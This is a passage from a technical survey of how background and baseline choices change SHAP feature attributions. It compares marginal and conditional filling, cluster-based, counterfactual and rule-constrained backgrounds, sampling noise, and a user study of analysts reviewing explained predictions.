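| Group 4 (28.0%) | 0.31 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Group 5 (2.1%) | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.47 | 0.01 |

Education's average attribution of −0.01 combines −0.47 against a few high-scoring people with 0.08 against more than a quarter of the rows. More than half the rows belong to people who also had low predictions, and comparisons with them explain almost nothing and mainly pull the averages towards zero. Grouping the rows shows this, but only after the attributions have been computed, and someone still has to look at the rows in each group to find out who is in it.

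### Groups that resemble the person

Other authors choose the group beforehand, by similarity to the explained input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee studied a network that predicts death within fifteen years from a US health survey. When they compared a 74-year-old man with 1,000 random participants, age and sex dominated the explanation. They also compared him with 1,000 men over 60, because epidemiologists would rarely compare him with a random sample. Sex then had no effect, age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more because he was active for an older man.

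To choose such groups automatically, they run k-means on a few selected features, in this study age and sex, to form eight clusters. Each person's background is the set of real rows in the cluster with the nearest centre, whereas the k-means summary in the SHAP software uses the centres themselves. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that people cannot change. This suits a patient looking for ways to lower a risk. It would be a poor choice for an audit of sex discrimination, because a man's sex receives zero when every background row is male, however heavily the model relies on it.

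Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested attributions for the cluster of men aged 62 to 75 by replacing the values of the features that had the highest attributions and measuring how far the prediction moved. Attributions from the cluster background did substantially better than those from the general population. But the replacement values were the averages of the same cluster, so the test favoured attributions that use that cluster as their reference. The three set out to check whether these attributions answer the narrower question, and the test confirms that they do.

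Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, choose the background for a person who wants to reverse a decision. Their method, CF-SHAP, uses the 100 training rows nearest to the explained input among those that received the opposite prediction. Distance is the sum of the percentile differences across all features. The method therefore compares a refused applicant who has a new account and no mortgage with similar people whom the model accepted, rather than with homeowners who opened their accounts decades ago.

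A Shapley attribution doesn't show the applicant which way to change a feature. CF-SHAP therefore adds a direction for each feature, which is up if the background's average is higher than the applicant's value and down if it is lower.

Albini and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on two credit datasets and one of wine ratings. Each user changed only the few features with the highest adverse attributions, in the suggested directions and in random proportions, until the model's decision flipped. The researchers measured the total change in percentiles. The table compares CF-SHAP with the strongest alternative, a background drawn from all rows that received the opposite prediction. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP led to a reversal with a smaller total change, minus the percentage in which it led to one with a larger total change.

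| Nearest rows used | Home equity loans, 1 feature | 5 features | Lending Club, 1 feature | 5 features | Wine, 1 feature | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −31.7 | −28.0 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 5.3 | −14.0 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 6.4 | −7.8 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 | −37.0 |

A single nearest row usually does much worse than ten or a hundred, which is some of the best evidence for using a population even when the aim is a comparison with someone similar. CF-SHAP's advantage over the ordinary background is less certain. With 100 rows, it does worse than the ordinary background on both credit datasets when the user can change only one feature. CF-SHAP also had better directions for changing features, because the alternative used one fixed direction per feature, taken from that feature's correlation with the outcome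 in the training data, so part of the gain may come from the directions rather than the background. The users were simulated, so the test doesn't show what real applicants would do with either explanation.

Personal backgrounds also make attributions harder to compare across applicants. Each applicant has a separate base value, so an income attribution of 0.10 in one explanation and one of 0.05 in another are measured relative to different groups. The neutral rows that Hentschel proposes avoid this problem because they are the same for everyone.

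### Combinations that cannot exist

The main objection to marginal filling is that it can create impossible inputs. Suppose a hospital's model uses sex and pregnancy, the explained patient is a pregnant woman, and one of the background rows is a man. The coalition that contains only pregnancy takes its other values from that row, so the model is run on a pregnant man. In the census data used in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), the same procedure can produce a husband who has never married. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the examples of people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose minimum oxygen level is above their average.

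Mase and colleagues conclude that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on the model's outputs for such inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the problem with a model that ignores its second feature and a version of that model altered only where there is almost no data. Both have a test error of zero, but marginal filling gives the second feature more credit than the first for over half the data points in the altered model.

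One reply is that these attributions are accurate. The altered model does depend on the second feature, though only for inputs that practically never occur, and marginal filling shows what the program does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) takes a similar position. It accepts that marginal filling evaluates impossible inputs, but holds that the method suits someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional filling suits someone interested in the correlations in the data. This answer is good for an engineer looking for hidden faults but poor for a refused applicant, whose explanation may depend on how the model scores people who could not exist.

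A more modest reply is to use background rows that resemble the explained input, since mixing the features of similar people more often gives a realistic result. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that their clusters could help with this, though they did not measure it. If the background contains only older men, the mixtures for an older male patient can't include a pregnant man, but they can still include an implausible combination of weight and blood pressure.

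Mase and colleagues' method, cohort Shapley, avoids mixing altogether. It defines the value of a coalition as the average prediction for the real rows similar to the explained input on the coalition's features. Adding a feature narrows this cohort. The method needs only the predictions, so it works for proprietary models, and they used it on COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. However, the method can give credit to features the model doesn't use. In their example, the model f = x₁ − 2x₂ ignores a third yes-or-no feature, and the explained input is (0, 0, 0). If the data contain all eight combinations once, the third feature receives 0. If (1, 1, 0) is impossible and therefore missing, it receives 2/63, or about 0.03. Mase and colleagues welcome this because they want to detect the influence of race on predictions from models that never receive race as an input.

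### Allowing only valid combinations

The August 2026 paper *RelShap* starts from marginal filling and removes the combinations that break known rules. Many training tables come from databases in which some columns determine others. RelShap collects these rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table, and the data, and lets the user review them. For each coalition, it fills in the values that the present features determine and takes the rest from the background.

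In the paper's loan example, a 35-year-old asks why a model refused their application. The features are age, life stage, employment and total transactions, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP gave life stage the highest attribution, 0.2299, partly by combining the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old's row. With RelShap, which sets life stage to "middle" whenever age is present, life stage received exactly zero and age became the top feature. The calculation covered every coalition and every background row, so sampling error cannot explain the change. The paper cautions that the zero may not carry over to other cases.

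One test of RelShap against a known answer used a predictor that outputs 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else. The predictor adds a penalty that depends on life stage, but only for invalid combinations of age and life stage, so for real people it uses age alone. Invalid combinations occurred in 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions, 4.8% of those under an estimated form of conditional filling, and 5.1% under the method from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, which confines the mixtures to regions with enough data. RelShap produced none and always ranked age above life stage. Each of the other methods ranked life stage first for some people, and Kernel SHAP did so more often as the penalty grew.

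RelShap was almost certain to pass this test, since the penalty applies only to inputs that it excludes by design. On nine other datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of the coalitions in standard methods broke at least one basic rule, depending on how the software sampled them. Enforcing the rules often changed which features ranked highest, but real data has no known answer to show which explanations are better, and the authors have not yet tested them with users.

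The rules can also mislead. A small dataset may contain a regularity that holds only by chance, and RelShap would enforce it. One optional mode looks up the original database record when the present features identify it. The applicant in the loan example is the only 35-year-old in the table, so age alone determines employment and transactions. Age then gets credit for the whole record in every coalition where it comes first.

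RelShap's general definition also conflicts with the causal argument for marginal filling. If the life stage "middle" is kept, the definition limits the absent age to values that fit it, so life stage could receive some credit even when the model uses only age. Janzing and colleagues objected to conditional filling for this reason. Anyone who accepts conditional filling for exact rules has to explain why a strong but inexact correlation, such as the one between income and savings, should be treated differently.

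## The case for inferring absent features from those present

RelShap enforces only exact rules, whereas conditional filling preserves every regularity in the data, including inexact ones such as the link between income and savings. The argument for conditional filling is that a model's outputs are meaningful only for inputs like those in its training data, so an explanation should use only such inputs.

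### A feature and its copy

Suppose two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₁. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1. The base value is 0.5.

| Features present | Value under marginal filling | Value under conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when x₂ is present without x₁. Marginal filling then draws x₁ from the whole population, so half the time it runs the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs. Conditional filling sets x₁ to 1, the value inferred from x₂. Under marginal filling, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so x₁ receives 0.5 and x₂ receives 0. Under conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each receives half the credit, 0.25, even though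 the model doesn't use x₂.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend this result in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. (The data manifold is, roughly, the set of inputs that can really occur.) They point out that a model's formula is partly arbitrary. In the example, f = x₂ and f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ give the same output as f = x₁ for every real case. Marginal filling gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 0.5 and 0 for f = x₁, 0 and 0.5 for f = x₂, and 1.5 and −1 for f = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25 in all three models, because it never runs the models on an input where they differ. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional attributions reflect the information in a feature, while marginal attributions reflect the model's algebra.

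In one experiment, a neural network was trained on census data from about 49,000 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was then trained further with a penalty for any change in output when the person's recorded sex was switched. The second network was as accurate as the first and agreed with it on over 98.5% of the data. Marginal filling gave sex an average attribution of zero in the second network, whereas conditional filling explained both networks similarly. The zero fairly describes how the second network computes its output. But an auditor who saw only the zero might think the network had stopped treating men and women differently, even though almost all of its predictions were the same as before.

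### Tests with known answers

Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which few people would dispute the correct explanation. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found all the outliers, and a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal filling failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was the most. Conditional filling failed far less often.

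Marginal filling did badly because mixing a point near 0 with a point near 1 turns two ordinary points into an outlier. The detector then responds to anomalies that the explained input doesn't have. However, Frye and colleagues calculated the conditional values from the distributions that generated the data, which a user with real data doesn't know.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) estimates the distribution of absent features given those present from data. It uses this in place of Kernel SHAP's marginal filling and keeps the rest of the method. In one simulation, with ten skewed, dependent features and a tree-based model, the average error of an attribution was 1.18 for ordinary Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for the paper's best method. In another, with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the paper's methods were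 more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from the exact conditional attributions, so marginal filling was bound to have larger errors when features were dependent. Their results show that the two kinds of attribution can differ widely and that conditional attributions can be estimated reasonably well with ten features and 2,000 training rows, but they don't show that conditional attributions are the right ones.

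The gap can also be large on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a mortgage-default model that used 28 features taken from bank transactions, and added up the attributions within twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under conditional filling and lowered it most under marginal filling.

### Estimating the missing distribution

The most direct estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match the explained input on every present feature. This works with a few yes-or-no features, but continuous values rarely match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every value is unique in the data, so that once any feature is present, the only matching row is the input itself. The first feature added in each order then gets the whole difference between the model's output for that input and its average output,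 and the others get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features receive equal attributions regardless of the model.

Aas and colleagues therefore also use rows that nearly match. They give each row the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input on the present features and σ is a number the user sets. If σ is small, the estimate depends on a few close rows and is noisy. Increasing σ gives more weight to rows that are too different, and as σ grows without limit the method approaches marginal filling. The weighting worked well with up to three features present. With more, there are too few close rows, and they got better results by assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution.

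Such an assumption introduces its own errors. Suppose two normally distributed features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. When x₁ is absent and x₂ is present, conditional filling draws x₁ from a normal distribution with mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². For the model f = x₁, the unused x₂ adds ρx₂ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it receives ρx₂/2. If the correlation is 0.8 but an analyst estimates it as 0.6, x₂ receives three quarters of the correct value. Marginal filling avoids this error because it doesn't require an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

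A second model can instead estimate the coalition's value directly, without first estimating a distribution for the absent features. It can learn this value from examples because the average output given the present features is also the prediction with the smallest squared error. Frye and colleagues trained one network to generate plausible values for absent features and another to predict the output from partial inputs. They compared the two on drug-use survey data with ten yes-or-no features, where exact matching was possible. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimated coalition values. Exact matching scored 0.0436, the lowest score possible. The predicting network scored 0.0441, the generating network 0.0536 and marginal filling 0.0634. The predicting network also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model, but users have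 to retrain it for every model they explain.

The most accurate approach is often to train a separate predictor for each coalition, which is slow. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* speeds this up with TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions on a new one without further training. On an abalone dataset with eight features, TabPFN improved on the best earlier score by 3.3% and took four minutes instead of about 12 hours, though on a different type of processor.

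TabPFN had the best scores on three of the five real datasets. On the other two, the models being explained were tree-based, and tree-based predictors did better. The paper calls TabPFN only slightly worse there, but on the wine data its best score was 0.129, closer to marginal filling's 0.145 than to random forests' 0.071. No estimator is best for every model, and users of real data can't check their attributions against the true ones.

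Users also need to know how uncertain an estimate is. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for an importance measure that divides the variance of the model's output among the features. In one simulation, the model was 2x₁ + x₃ and the unused x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Conditional filling gave x₁ an importance of 2.72 and x₂ an importance of 1.28, while marginal filling gave x₁ 4 and x₂ exactly 0.

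The first two figures are easy to derive. Alone, x₂ explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of the variance that comes from x₁, and once x₁ is known it explains nothing more, so its average contribution is 1.28. Gnasso's 95% intervals for conditional importance contained the true value only 77% of the time for x₁ and 70% for x₂. They also missed it too often at a correlation of 0.9, and larger samples did not help. The uncertainty estimates are therefore least reliable when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice of filling matters most.

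Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, a package for R and Python that offers conditional filling, and report that almost all the alternatives compute only marginal attributions. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models, is a partial exception. It is meant to estimate conditional attributions but is often far off. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, its error was 1.181, practically the same as Kernel SHAP's.

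### Should an unused feature get credit?

Sundararajan and Najmi object to what conditional filling tries to measure, so even a perfect estimate would not satisfy them. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. If a regulator required a lender's model to ignore a certain feature, a conditional attribution could make the lender appear to have broken the rule even though the model ignored that feature.

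They also show that a conditional attribution can move in the opposite direction to the feature's effect. Suppose the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, and the model is 100x₁ + x₂. The attribution of x₂ is 16.1 for the input (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1), so raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 but lowers the attribution by 24. This happens because x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1, which adds 100 to the output. Someone trying to raise their score could easily conclude that they should lower x₂.

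The defence is that an unused feature can carry information about the output. In the example with the copy, anyone who knows that x₂ is 1 can predict the output perfectly. For a more realistic case, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses health data on 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not an input, but conditional filling gives it credit when the analyst adds it to the features to explain, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. The same technique could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

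Both sides therefore appeal to fairness, but they are concerned about different wrongs. A regulator who forbids lenders to use sex as an input needs marginal filling, since conditional filling can give sex a nonzero attribution even when the model doesn't use it. A regulator who worries about lower scores for women, whichever inputs produce them, learns little from a marginal attribution of zero. By contrast, when only sex is present, the conditional value is the average output for people of that sex. An auditor who finds that sex receives zero under marginal filling but not under conditional filling has reason to look for other inputs that stand in for it.

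### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes to settle the dispute by matching the method to the purpose, using marginal filling to be true to the model and conditional filling to be true to the data. Two experiments support the proposal.

In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default on loans, and simulated applicants set their features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest attribution. Their predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal attributions. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

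The second experiment is more informative. It used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, and simulated a drug response that was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by aggregate SHAP value recovered more of the 40 under conditional filling than under marginal filling. The lasso can drop a gene that affects the response and keep a correlated one that doesn't. Conditional filling gives the dropped gene some credit even though the model doesn't use it, which is appropriate here because the gene does affect the response.

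However, marginal filling did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the filling method.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, think neither filling is sound in general and call the choice a catch-22. They object that marginal filling produces impossible inputs and that a dishonest developer can exploit it. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the artificial mixtures, so Kernel SHAP makes them look harmless.

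Another fault of conditional filling is that its attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input being explained is (1, 1). The base value is 0.25, the value with one feature present is 0.5, and each feature receives 0.375. If the analyst also lists x₃, an exact copy of x₂ that the model doesn't use, x₁ receives about 0.417, and x₂ and x₃ receive about 0.167 each.

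| Features listed | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.375 | 0.375 | not listed |
| x₁, x₂ and its copy x₃ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The copy takes a share of x₂'s credit and also raises the attribution of x₁, because x₁ is now more often added when the value of x₂ is already known, and it then contributes 0.5 instead of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree because one listed a redundant feature and the other didn't. Under marginal filling, adding a copy that the model doesn't use would not change the attributions of the other features.

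*Asymmetric Shapley values* partly fixes this by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₃, then x₃, the copy, receives zero and x₂ receives 0.333. But x₁ still receives 0.417, because it comes after x₂ in two of the three remaining orders. The method also requires the analyst to know the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation. *RelShap* requires less prior knowledge, but it also moves less of the credit. In its example of a linear model where x₁ determines x₂, half of the credit that marginal filling gives to x₂ goes to x₁ instead.

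The two papers are partly compatible. A user who knows the purpose can choose the right filling, and Gnasso likewise treats the two fillings as measures of different quantities. But a purpose such as learning about the data doesn't determine which columns to list, so conditional attributions still depend on a choice that the user has to justify separately.

### What a zero means under conditional filling

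Under conditional filling, a feature receives exactly zero either because it does not change the expected output in any coalition or because its effects in different coalitions cancel.

The first case can occur even if the model uses the feature. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is x₁ − x₂, the output is 0 for every real input. Every coalition therefore has the value 0, and both features receive zero. Marginal filling would give them 0.5 and −0.5 for the input (1, 1).

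Cancellation occurs, for example, in the model 3x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1), when both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.5, so the expected output rises from 0 to 0.5. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ lowers the expected output from 2.5 to 2. The two effects average to zero, so x₂ receives an attribution of exactly zero, whereas marginal filling would give it −1.

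This kind of cancellation cannot affect Gnasso's measure of importance over the whole dataset, because knowing one more feature never makes the best prediction of the output worse on average. A feature's contribution to a coalition is therefore never negative, and the measure is zero only if the feature adds nothing to any coalition.

A constant feature receives zero under both marginal and conditional filling if the background comes from the data and the explained input has the same constant value. Marginal filling leaves the feature unchanged because every background row has the same value for it as the explained input. Under conditional filling, conditioning on a value that every row shares excludes no rows, so the expected output stays the same.

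## How far the choice of background changes the attributions

Suppose we want to explain the sum f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ for the input (1, 2, 3, 4), where the output is 10. With an all-zeros baseline, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a background of 100 rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, each feature averages about 5, so the attributions are about −4, −3, −2 and −1. Every sign has changed, and x₁ now has the largest attribution in magnitude instead of the smallest.

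Some users have to invent a background in this way. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes software for explaining automated decision services, some of which follow written rules and have no training data. The toolkit's version of SHAP offers several ways to generate a background.

The attributions in the example change because of both sampling noise and the choice of background. The 100 rows are random, so another draw would give slightly different attributions, typically off by about 0.3. Using 10,000 rows would reduce this noise to about 0.03. The choice of background has a separate effect, because attributions with the zero background measure the difference from zero, while those with the sampled rows measure the difference from a typical row. Adding rows therefore only brings the attributions closer to −4, −3, −2 and −1, never to the 1, 2, 3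 and 4 obtained with the zero background.

### One function, several distributions

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) compares four backgrounds for the same functions at the input (1, 1, 1). The table gives the attributions of x₁, x₂ and x₃ for a linear function and for the same function with an interaction added. In the correlated background, the correlation is 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, 0.75 between x₂ and x₃, and 0.5 between x₁ and x₃. Herren and colleagues used conditional filling for this background. The row for marginal filling follows from the formulas and is not from their paper.

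| Background | −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ | −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Single row (0, 0, 0) | −2, 1.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Independent features, mean 0 | −2, 1.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Correlated features, mean 0, conditional filling | −0.39, −0.03, 0.41 | −0.47, −0.01, −0.02 |
| Correlated features, mean 0, marginal filling | −2, 1.5, 0.5 | −2, 1.25, 0.25 |
| Independent features, mean (1, 1, 1), small spread | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

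For the linear function, the attribution of x₂ is 1.5 with independent features and almost 0 with correlated features and conditional filling. The filling rule causes this change, because correlations don't affect a linear function's attributions under marginal filling. They matter somewhat when the function has an interaction, because the average of x₂x₃ over the background is 0.75 with correlated features and 0 with independent ones.

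The background centred on the explained input gives every feature an attribution of zero, because the model's average output over that background equals the output being explained. Herren and colleagues say that each of these backgrounds is plausible in some circumstances, but that they are far from interchangeable. They conclude that users cannot choose which Shapley values to use on statistical grounds alone, because the background partly defines what SHAP estimates.

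### How much noise a hundred rows leave

Yuan and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence on sampling noise, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Attributions for deep-learning models became more stable as the background grew from 100 rows to 1,000, but larger backgrounds required more computation.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports a larger test with four datasets and five types of model. The researchers kept the trained model fixed, explained each prediction five times, each with a new background of 100 training rows, and compared every pair of runs. In a separate comparison, they retrained the model and kept the explanation settings fixed.

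One applicant in the German Credit dataset is an extreme example of the noise. The model gave the applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The three features with the largest attributions were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Over the five runs, the attribution of credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

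The next table gives results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn backgrounds of 100 rows. The last two columns are percentages of all pairs of runs.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Different top three | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
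| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The attributions themselves changed little. The researchers also measured the straight-line distance between each pair of explanations, and it almost never exceeded their reference level for random variation. But when several features have similar attributions, a small change can reorder them. That should matter to a bank that tells applicants the top three reasons for a refusal, even if it may not matter to someone who reads the attribution values.

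Using more background rows reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to about zero when the background was the whole training set of 313 rows. But larger backgrounds take more computation. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 rows each took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and 1,600 rows require 16 times as many runs of the model. Some SHAP routines automatically reduce a large background to a sample.

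The German Credit results were different. Even with all 790 training rows as background, the top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them, so the remaining disagreement comes from sampling coalitions. The other three datasets have at most ten features, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate every coalition, and the variation there must come from the background. The researchers are more cautious and do not claim to have separated the two sources in general.

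On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, while on the two large ones it generally changed them less. A user with a few hundred rows of data may therefore gain little from a bigger background if retraining would produce a different model.

Choosing the rows more carefully helped only a little. A method called "compress then explain" picks 100 rows that together resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, it lowered the share of pairs with a different top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Conditional filling is also noisy. On Diabetes, repeated runs for the FT-Transformer gave the same top three features in 85.7% of pairs under conditional filling and 73.8% under marginal filling. The two calculations used different amounts of sampling, so the gap may not be due to the filling.

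### Stable answers to another question

A k-means summary made the explanations far more repeatable, but they could still differ from explanations that used the full training set as background. The researchers compared each explanation with one that used the full set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 89% of comparisons when the background was a k-means summary, but in only 6% when it was a random sample of 100 rows.

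The discrepancy arises because a k-means summary, unlike a random sample, is a different background from the full training set. Rerunning the explanation would not reveal the discrepancy, because the runs agree with each other. To measure it, a user has to compute at least some explanations with the full training set or a large random sample of it.

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, found an even larger change in physics models called neural operators, which take values across a region and predict another physical quantity across the same region. One of them predicts the pressure of a fluid in a porous material from the material's permeability, or how easily fluid passes through each part. Stiller and colleagues divided the input into 1,024 cells, treated each cell as a feature, and computed the attributions with two baselines. One set absent cells to zero, and the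 other to the average of that input.

Knowing the attributions for one baseline was almost no help in predicting those for the other. Over 30 test inputs, with three predictions explained for each, the median correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.24. In a second problem, in which a substance spreads through a material and partly sticks to it, the median was −0.02.

Noise cannot explain why the same method gives unrelated attributions when the baseline changes. Stiller and colleagues used 300,000 model runs for each set of reference attributions. They also computed integrated gradients, a quite different method that involves no random sampling. For each baseline, its median correlation with the reference attributions was at least 0.95 on both problems.

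The physics explains the difference in the first problem. A cell with zero permeability blocks fluid, so the zero baseline turns parts of the material into solid barriers. The cells around the point of interest then get most of the credit, because they control whether fluid can reach it. With the average as baseline, fluid can flow everywhere, and cells across the whole material contribute. Stiller and colleagues recommend a mean baseline when zero is not a physically possible value. This is good advice, but it depends on knowledge of the material, which the attributions don't provide.

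### What analysts did with different explanations

Different attributions matter in practice only if they change what people do. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether they do with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, covering maternal health, credit, home equity loans, income and card fraud, and the predictions came from logistic regression and LightGBM, a tree-based model.

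For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences generated from them, such as one saying that the person's age was high. They could also look up all the feature values. They then marked the case as a risk or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. They could not go back to earlier cases. The screen looked the same throughout, but the attributions came from one of eight definitions chosen at random. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

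The table covers six of the eight definitions. The clarity column compares the odds that a participant called an explanation clear with the average for all explanations. The other two columns compare the odds of a correct decision and of higher confidence with the odds in cases without an explanation.

| How absent features get their values | Correct decision | Clear | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
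| All zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal filling | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal filling | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional filling | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

None of the definitions reliably improved decisions, but several made participants more confident. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. They conclude that the choice of definition had no meaningful effect on review time, but in their data the median review took about 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation.

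The finding on accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because each definition had only about 400 reviews if the reviews were spread evenly. Marginal filling's figure was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.14, and joint-marginal filling's was 1.19, with a standard error of 0.23. The study therefore can't rule out that one definition harms decisions moderately and the other helps.

The attributions the participants saw were also sometimes inaccurate. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions for each definition. The network's top feature matched that of a careful Kernel SHAP calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% of the time for conditional filling. For a definition based on artificial cases that received the opposite decision, the figure was 53%. These last explanations therefore often named the wrong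 top feature, yet they raised the odds of higher confidence among participants by 55%.

The background can affect how clear an explanation seems and how confident people feel, but this study doesn't show that any background helps them decide correctly, so high confidence is a poor reason to choose one.

### Why faithfulness tests cannot choose a background

Researchers often compare explanations using faithfulness tests, which check whether the features with large attributions affect the model's output. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first and measures how quickly the prediction changes. But like the Shapley calculation, the test needs a rule for representing removed features.

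In the sum from the start of this section, the zero baseline ranks x₄ first and the uniform background ranks x₁ first. If the test replaces a removed feature with 0, removing x₄ changes the output by 4 and removing x₁ changes it by only 1, so the test favours the zero baseline. If the test uses 5 instead, removing x₄ changes the output by 1 and removing x₁ changes it by 4, so it favours the uniform background. Each background does best on the test that shares its rule for replacing features. One of the tests by Izzo and colleagues and Hentschel's measure of neutrality similarly favoured their own backgrounds.

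In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the zero baseline had the best average score on the deletion test. A background limited to rows with particular model outputs did best on the insertion test, which adds features back in order of importance. The paper does not specify which values replaced the removed features, so a reader can't tell how far either result depends on the test and the explanation replacing features in the same way. Participants found explanations from both backgrounds more confusing than average. None of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

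Stiller and colleagues used a different test, checking how well the present cells' summed attributions predicted the value of each of 10,000 random coalitions. A perfect prediction scores 1. For their own method, the zero and mean baselines scored 0.950 and 0.985 on the fluid problem, and 0.994 and 0.915 on the spreading substance. They saw no meaningful effect of the baseline on faithfulness, even though the attributions were uncorrelated.

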